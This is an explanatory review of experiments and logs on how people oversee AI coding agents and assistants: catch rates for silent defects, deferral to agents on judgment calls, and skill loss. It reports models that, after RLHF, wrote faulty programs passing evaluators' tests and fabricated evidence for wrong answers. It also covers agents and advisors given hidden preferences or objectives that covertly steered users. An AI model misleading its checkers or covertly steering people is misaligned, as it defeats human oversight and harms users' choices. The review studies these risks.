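In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people far more to work with than a permission prompt, which shows one command with little context. Their 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent about it. They could submit a task only after it passed automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions.

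In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a "blatant" defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the other two it had a "silent" defect, which passed the checks. One silent defect was in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

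Participants readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for fixed ones (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second).

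Dissanayake and colleagues separate how careful people felt, what they visibly did to check, and whether they dealt with the defect. They traced each of the 71 tasks through the steps that a successful check requires:

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
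| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, one by reading the code. Laziness explains few of the failures, since participants did something extra in more than 90% of tasks. Badly aimed effort caused the most failures, such as running the same example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence of a defect but misread it. The single detection probability *d* in the checking model therefore combines several abilities, and telling people to check more would improve only some of them.

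One kind of self-assessment was related to whether participants caught silent defects. They rated how thoroughly they had checked at 4.14 on average when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. But repairing a defect takes time, and finding one may make people feel they were thorough, so neither result shows that an extra five minutes would have exposed the missed defects. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether participants had caught a defect.

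A visible failure seems to make people check more carefully for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, users of an agent that rarely fails would get few reminders to keep checking its work.

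The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They checked about as often in both rounds but recognised more of the defects in the second. This suggests that people can learn to check better within an hour or so. The improvement may also be partly an effect of the experiment. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "a trap in the questions", and four of every six outputs were defective, a rate at which few people would keep using an agent.

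Writers aren't obviously better than programmers at catching AI errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder during AI-assisted writing. Without such a prompt, people correctly judged whether an AI response had a problem in an estimated 52% of cases. The estimate was 58% with the most successful prompt and 33% with the least successful one, which asked about assumptions.

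### Varying the quality of the AI

None of these results shows that better systems make people worse at checking. An experiment would have to give similar people AI systems of different quality to show that.

An early experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, used predictive rather than generative AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters got either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and those who got advice were told its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and only the remaining 32 counted.

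Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system and followed the advice less often. They were also more accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The benefit of the weaker system came mostly from more experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's regression results that recruiters' plain accuracy was 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the stronger one. The one-percentage-point difference between the two systems is too small to support the popular conclusion that good AI made recruiters worse. Collins also notes that the instructions described the systems in different words ("pleased" or "very pleased", "some" or "a few" mistakes), so it is impossible to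 tell whether recruiters reacted to the accuracy or to the description. Collins doubts the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

Judging by the accuracy figures, "asleep" also looks like the wrong diagnosis. Out of 100 applications, the stronger system got about 85 right and the recruiters who used it got about 74 right. Because the decision was yes or no, recruiters who departed from the advice either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. They must have spoiled about 11 more answers than they corrected. If they caught 5 of the 15 errors, they also overturned about 16 correct recommendations. With the weaker system, corrections and spoiled answers roughly cancelled out. A catch rate alone doesn't count the correct answers people overturn, so someone can raise it by objecting to everything.

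*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a much broader test that used generative AI. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes each, either unaided or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, the answers that models produced alone improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. People's work with the models stayed at about 4.35, whichever model they used.

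People using the weakest models improved on what the AI could do alone, from roughly 3.5 to 4.3, but people using the strongest models scored lower than the AI alone. Merali concludes that people made good drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level. The grades don't show this directly, since participants may have asked the chatbot to do only part of the task or explained it badly. But a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, and the strongest models could reach that alone, so many participants evidently could not get such an answer or didn't recognise that it was better than their own version.

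Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* models how workers respond when an AI system improves. Workers who judge the system correctly spend less effort on each project and complete more of them, and total performance rises. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better system lowers total performance. Merali's participants produced work of constant quality in less time, so they did not get worse overall, but they missed a chance to improve quality.

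Two further experiments suggest that people's habits respond less neatly to an AI's accuracy than such models assume. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had assigned to tables of emissions data. Changing the AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they handled the next seven. But when finding an error meant more work, because people had to supply a correction for each label they rejected, they made fewer corrections and let more errors through, as the checking model predicts for a higher *c*. They also rejected fewer correct labels, and their overall accuracy rose from 66% to 68%.

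*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a language model as the checker, and it behaved almost exactly as the incentive account predicts. It reviewed drafts by another model and could look up up to nine facts. In one test, 30% of the drafts were defective but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, and the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups than when it had the true rate. Across a range of stated error rates, 96% of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine, and the switch from none to nine came between 2% and 5%. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it fixed the figure. The people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study sometimes had the evidence and still missed the defect, so the same incentives can't fully explain their behavior.

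People can also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying hard. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors disproportionately missed rare targets, and argues that verifying a very accurate system can therefore become more expensive. If that research applies to generated text and code, *d* falls along with the error rate *p*, and paying people to stay vigilant would recover only part of the loss.

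More autonomous systems do not necessarily feel easier to supervise. The 2014 meta-analysis of older automation found that workload fell somewhat as automation increased. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which recorded programmers' brain activity with EEG, found a higher mental load and less interest in the work with a coding agent than with AI that did not act on its own. Participants who used the agent on an old, inherited codebase also reported more trust in AI than the others. On this evidence, people may find checking an agent both tiring and dull, which is bad for oversight that depends on self-control.

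### When the AI is better than its checker

A person checking an AI's work may add errors as well as remove them, and so may leave it worse than the AI alone would have. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly on AI that was not generative. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (about 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect), but 0.23 worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

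The average combines gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights the same meta-analysis's comparison by relative ability. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content. They found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

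The same group has since made the meta-analysis update automatically. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), published in October, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effects. In the 171 cases where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margin of error, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the earlier figure of 0.23, so the update confirms the shortfall but doesn't show that it has grown. Results vary enormously between experiments.

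For oversight, the split by relative ability matters more than the average. It implies that as systems overtake people at a task, people's corrections will start to damage the result instead of improving it, unless they change how they intervene. This quantifies Bainbridge's irony of asking someone to judge a machine that does the job better. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a person whose role is to prevent disasters. An overseer who slightly worsens routine answers could still be worth having if they stopped the one action that would destroy a company's data, though the results from the 1,053 testers give little reason to expect that they would.

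### Errors that look right

Catch rates depend heavily on which errors the experimenter chooses. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in another. If more capable systems make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones could be the kind people miss.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how wrong AI suggestions affected people who reported illegal online content and had to pick the legal provision it violated. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy. Near misses lowered it most, and suggestions that were entirely out of scope lowered it least. If a system's errors changed from being far off to being near misses, they would therefore become harder to correct even if users stayed equally alert, although the experiment compared kinds of error, not successive systems.

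Training might also make errors more convincing. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would. If raters can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that errors became more convincing under ordinary training.

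They compared models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. After the training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their wrong answers more often:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
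| Questions, with a general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators wrote few and simple tests, about 2.4 per program in a pilot. To mimic this, the programming training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Later work has undermined the claim that ordinary training caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that during training on the question task, the software cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of examples. The model that gave the rewards never saw the passages. As a result, the trained model could only learn to sound convincing.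 When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward, with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared.

Chandna and colleagues reran only that one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. The approval rates in the table can therefore still be used as evidence of how easily a persuasive wrong answer gets past someone with a few minutes to check it, but they are no longer good evidence of how often normal training produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues do accept the general point that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

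*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives that point some support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a test about shopping advice, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, evasive wording and technically true but misleading statements. This experiment did not test whether readers noticed these problems.

### Losing the skill to check

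Checking well takes knowledge of the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend across the groups was statistically significant. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the agents' mistakes, so practice at supervising does not seem to replace practice at programming.

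Beginners may also defer too much to AI. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 study of people reading medical images with AI suggestions, in which inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestions were good and 19.8% of the time when they were bad.

These comparisons between experts and beginners don't show that using AI causes anyone to lose skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested AI's effect on skill more directly by randomly assigning 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill that someone correcting generated code needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more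 than those who had it write the code. The study measured how well developers acquired a new skill in one short session, not the loss of existing skill.

The best-known evidence on the loss of existing skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. The AI was also a detector, and the doctors still did the examinations themselves, unlike people who delegate whole tasks to an agent.

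People who work with AI may start making less effort before they lose knowledge. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI performed worse once it was removed, and takes this as evidence that getting good results easily changes how much effort people think a task deserves. For someone checking code, this could matter as much as forgetting how the code works, because finding silent defects means searching without any visible sign of a problem. Lost effort might be quick to restore, unlike lost knowledge.

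### What short tasks with planted errors leave out

In most of these experiments, people did a short task that somebody else had defined and that had one clear error or a known right answer. This design leaves out much of what happens when people use an agent for their own work.

People should find it easier to catch errors in their own projects, because they know what they want, may recognise a wrong result without any test, lose something if an error gets through, and can come back to the work the next day. But they may also approve hundreds of actions in a week and build on code they have never read. An early mistake can then shape everything that follows until it no longer looks like a mistake. The students and testers in these studies never had to deal with an error they had missed a month earlier.

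The experiments also provide little evidence about how the same person changes over time. Dell'Acqua varied accuracy and Merali varied the model, but neither planted the same defects in the output of successive generative systems and counted how many of the defects people found. No one followed developers for a year to see whether they became better at spotting an agent's typical mistakes while forgetting how to do the work themselves. Both changes could happen together, and a one-hour session would not detect either of them.

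Researchers could run the missing experiment by hiding defects in real projects over several months. But they would need consent from people who care about those projects, and those people would probably then check more carefully.

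## Experiments on who makes the judgment calls

Many choices in professional work have no single right answer, so experimenters can't study them by planting errors. Two competent analysts can measure the success of a farming programme in different ways, and someone checking their work for errors will find nothing to fix. If working with AI causes people to lose control over the goals, that could easily happen in choices like these.

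Deferral means adopting the system's preference on a choice that the person was meant to make. Most research on AI advice studies overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation. People can defer even when the recommendation isn't wrong, and the resulting work may be excellent. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The company's researchers tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

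### Five decisions without a wrong answer

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what caused what) an analysis to do with Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board's threshold for this decision was a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

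The analysis involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
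| How to average | Weight farms by production | Count every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to drop that option if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

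The choice of measure can decide whether the service meets the board's threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm harvests 5.00 tonnes per hectare at an operating cost of $1,000, and that with the adviser's help it harvests 5.30 tonnes at a cost of $1,040. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, comfortably above the threshold. Yield per $1,000 rises by only 1.9%, from 5.00 to about 5.10 tonnes, which is below it. Yield per hectare makes sense for a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per $1,000 for one that is short of money.

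The method of averaging can have the same effect. If nine small farms each gain 5%, and a large farm that produces as much as all nine together gains nothing, the average gain is 4.5% per farm but 2.5% when weighted by production.

Most of these planning decisions also reflect what the cooperative wants, such as whether a large farm's harvest should count for more than a small one's. Only the method of comparing farms is mainly technical. The split Anthropic found in coding sessions between what to build and how to build it is less clear here, because choosing how to measure productivity also determines what it means for the service to work. In Kim and colleagues' terms for goals, the board had set the desired outcome, which was a decision about the service, and left many of the requirements open.

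### How much the agent's preference decided

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's assigned preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trial's main estimate expresses the same result as a difference. Analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If the coin flips split evenly, agreement equals 50% plus half that difference, or 86%.

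The gap is the better measure of influence. Assuming nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. The analysts decided the other 28% themselves, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance.

Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered three other estimates alongside this one:

| What the agent's preference affected | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
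|---|---|---|
| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Switching sides after taking a position | +53 | below 0.001 |

If the agent's preference had no effect on the recommendation, a gap of at least 17 points would still appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). This is above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, but it is not evidence that the preference had no effect. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to one of roughly 35 points.

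The direct effect was probably weaker because by then the analysts had their own estimate to compare with the board's threshold. But that estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The coin flips that set those preferences have 16 possible combinations, so with only 50 analysts some of the pattern could be luck. Still, the invented farms show how the earlier decisions could shape the recommendation. An agent that has persuaded the analyst to measure yield per unit of cost may not need to argue for a recommendation at all. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would then miss the choices that largely determined it.

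In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency for the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments towards it. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

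Forming an opinion first gave analysts limited protection against being swayed by the agent. When analysts had taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 points more than when it agreed. This figure comes from relatively few cases, since analysts took a side first in at most about a quarter of decisions.

### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected that the agent's preferences were assigned, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

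This may not be self-deception, because the analysts may have understood the agent's argument, found it convincing and adopted it. People who have to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they learned them. Nobody thinks a statistician dishonest for repeating an argument from a textbook without naming the textbook.

The missing source is more of a problem for whoever receives the report. A board that reads a good argument for measuring yield per hectare can't tell whether its analyst compared the two measures or just heard about one of them first. Turner worries about analyses that look sound but depend heavily on choices their author barely considered. Asking the author may not help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which a manipulated list price influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as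 heavily as it influenced undergraduates when they valued a property. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

The analysts had a reasonable defence for following the agent. Both options were acceptable, so following it didn't make the analysis wrong, and someone with no firm view has a reason to accept a good, honest argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along. Going along is clearly a failure of oversight, while being persuaded is less clearly one. Persuasion would be more reassuring if the analysts had also heard the case for the other option.

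The analysts may also have had some reason to trust the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial, because all 50 analysts in the trial had an agent and the coin flips determined only which options it favoured. Unless the people who worked without AI were also chosen at random, some of the difference could come from differences between the two groups.

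If most of the difference is real, an analyst who refused all help to stay independent would probably deliver worse work. The agent can therefore improve an analysis while taking over some of its judgment calls. An organisation that measured only errors and hours would see the improvement but not that its analysts were deferring to the agent.

The planted preferences make the trial a clean test of influence but less representative of ordinary use. An agent that wasn't told to take sides might present both options to people and influence them less. It might also just write the code for one option, and people can hardly resist a preference if they don't notice there was a choice.

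Ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the trial spread analysts over both options, but a shared default would push them all the same way, which makes ordinary use worse in one respect. If analysts left to themselves would split evenly between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost, and the default had the same 72-point influence as the planted preferences, 86% would choose the default. Ten cooperatives that each hired their own analyst would mostly get the same choice and might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. 凤凰网 says the researchers warn of such a "false consensus".

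KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from picking whichever analysis produces the most interesting result. Late registration can't plausibly explain a gap of 72 points, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

The trial provides limited evidence about other work because the analysts did a single task with synthetic data and, although they knew the statistical methods, were new to the subject. An agronomist who has argued about measures of yield for years would probably be harder to influence. So would the members of a real cooperative, who know whether they are short of land or money and would be affected by the decision. The trial is therefore strong evidence that people defer when filling in the details of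 somebody else's goal, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a goal of their own.

In the trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. The trial had only 50 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate protective effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that expertise helped on a different kind of task. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test from a major US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output.

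The two results are compatible. Expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution, but it doesn't tell them which of two valid ones to prefer.

### Opinions from a writing assistant

Writers face the same problem when they decide what to argue. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The writers then answered a survey on their attitudes to social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

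The assistant affected both the posts and the writers' own attitudes. The posts alone can't rule out that people accepted convenient sentences they didn't believe, but the survey makes this less likely because writers no longer gained anything by agreeing with the assistant. People took the survey right after the writing task, so it doesn't show that the change lasted. Writing an argument may also persuade the writer, whoever suggested it.

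*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that later experiments also found both effects, and it examines how they come about. It combines interviews with 19 people who had written with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central activity and replaced some of the writers' own thinking. Writers often saw suggestions before they had fully worked out their ideas, and then developed what the assistant had offered. The agent in the farm trial had the same advantage, because its output came before most analysts had formed a position.

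The writers didn't notice the assistant's influence, and they felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for effective oversight, the writers had causal power but incomplete epistemic access, since they didn't know how the assistant was affecting their ideas. Editing would help only if they had a view of their own to compare with the suggestion.

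In this kind of writing, a person can settle the point of the whole essay by accepting a suggestion about what to argue, a decision that counting only corrections would miss. The work is easy to mistake for error patching because the person reads what the machine produces and accepts, rejects or corrects it.

People can also follow AI towards options that are worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. In it, 233 people rated options before and after consulting an AI advisor about financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best.

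Some of the advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and one version also had established influence tactics. These advisors shifted participants' preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned advisor helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. Some participants may have sensed that something was wrong, but most did not.

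The experiment is evidence against part of the analysts' defence. People also defer when one option is better than the others, so following the agent could do harm elsewhere even though it did none in the farm trial. But the researchers decided which option was best, and choosing a fitness tracker in an experiment is very different from directing one's own project.

### Do experts still judge better than models?

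If two options are equally defensible, neither people nor models can choose between them more accurately. Other judgment calls, such as which research project to pursue, can turn out well or badly. Deferring to the model on those does more harm if people judge better than the model, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

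Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

This apparent human advantage rests on a 77% figure that applies only to cases in which a researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted, and rose further when the difference in scores also had to be large. Experts therefore seem to share a judgment about some clear cases that the models fail to reproduce, but they had little shared judgment about most pairs of proposals.

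Fable 5's errors also have a fairly specific cause. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, its choices matched the researchers' 69% of the time. Its overall score was 60%, so it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that when models compared two answers to the same question, they put too much weight on how directly each proposal answered it, although the scoring guide said not to focus on that. Removing the question improved the models' results on these pairs by 17 points. A fault this narrow may be easier to fix than a general lack of judgment. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a score slightly below chance doesn't show that a model judges worse than one slightly above it.

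A reader who commented on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the reader pointed out that the model used little text for reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. The test may therefore compare first impressions. It also treats the researchers' preferences as correct without checking which projects would have succeeded.

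*InsightPro* (2026) found no such human advantage. Three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields without knowing which AI system had produced each one. Averaged over six criteria, including novelty and importance, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with theirs. The exception was soundness, which was also the criterion the experts agreed on least.

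Baig and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which may partly explain why their results differ. The two tests also measure different things, since a model can score a varied set of ideas much as experts do and still choose wrongly between two proposals that answer the same question. GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas it scored, and three experts are a small group to represent expert opinion in 12 fields. Neither result supports a general claim that people have better research judgment than models, or that they have lost their advantage.

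Experiments that compare judgments with later outcomes could settle more than tests of agreement. *rTaste* (2026) asks agents to propose small experiments, carries out every proposal and compares the results with what the agents expected. The agents' judgment of their own proposals was a weak point. *rTaste* also cites a risk assessment by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This is reassuring about who has the authority to decide, although the farm analysts had that authority too.

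## Logs of work with coding agents

Unlike the experiments, session logs record people working on their own projects, with no planted errors or assigned preferences. Most of the large collections come from programming, where agents are common and the tools store every message. The logs show what people use their messages for, so they are good evidence on the composition claim, but they are weaker evidence on the effectiveness claim because the number of defects is unknown.

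### What people write to an agent

The SWE-chat logs come from developers who installed Entire.io, a tool that records sessions with coding agents and links them to commits, the changes a developer saves to a project. By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 user messages. They count in turns, each made up of one user message and everything the agent does in response.

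In the Claude Code sessions, which made up about 69% of the total, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5%. Users therefore stepped in on about half of turns, and did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

Pushback here covers corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("I get a 404 now"). A message such as "on second thought, skip the tests" also counts as a correction, although the user changed the plan and the agent did nothing wrong. But "change the button color to blue" counts as ordinary progress, even if the agent chose the first color badly, so the pushback rate leaves out some patching.

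A language model assigned these labels. On 100 messages that two researchers had also labelled, it correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the overall pushback rate may be about right, but small differences in that rate mean little.

When the same messages are labelled by purpose, debugging accounts for only 12.1% of them, the same share as requests for new code, while questions about existing code account for 18.2%. One reason for the gap between 12% and 46% is that the model labelling pushback was given the earlier conversation, while the model labelling purposes was given each message on its own and so could not tell that a message like "same as before" was a complaint. Another is that many corrections concern code that runs without errors. Estimates of how much human input is patching could therefore be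 one-eighth or nearly one-half, depending on which labels are used.

Pushback also varied with the kind of work, reaching 74% of messages about the visible parts of applications, such as screens and buttons. People can easily see when a screen looks wrong, and they often have strong preferences about how it should look. A low rate for other work could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes, or that its mistakes were harder to see.

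Baumann and colleagues classified whole sessions and found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects details under a stable goal. Expert nitpickers made up 36.7% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, while "mind changers", who change the goal midway, made up 4.6%. In other sessions, mind changers made up 8.0%. This seems to fit the composition claim that people patch details under a fixed goal. However, the researchers instructed the classifier to prefer "expert nitpicker" for anyone with specific technical demands, even if they rarely corrected anything. Some of these users may mainly have given precise orders, which is goal setting. A stable goal also doesn't mean that the user has lost control of it, since people also keep goals they hold firmly.

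Users also overrule agents by deleting code without writing a message, so a count of messages misses this work. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, and users deleted about 30% before committing. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

*Programming by Chat* covers people who worked with an assistant inside a code editor, mostly on small personal projects. Tang and colleagues labelled the purpose of each of the 74,998 messages and compared those that opened a session with those that came later:

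| Purpose of the message | Opening messages | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something new | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Supply information | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Set rules for how the assistant behaves | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Redirect output that runs but misses the intention | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Tell the assistant to continue | 1.7% | 6.2% |

Part of this pattern is inevitable, because nobody can correct output that doesn't exist yet. But people kept asking for new features after the opening message. Applying the percentages to the 11,579 opening messages and about 63,400 later ones gives roughly 1,840 such requests at the start of sessions and 2,560 afterwards. Looking for goals only in the first prompt would therefore miss more than half of them.

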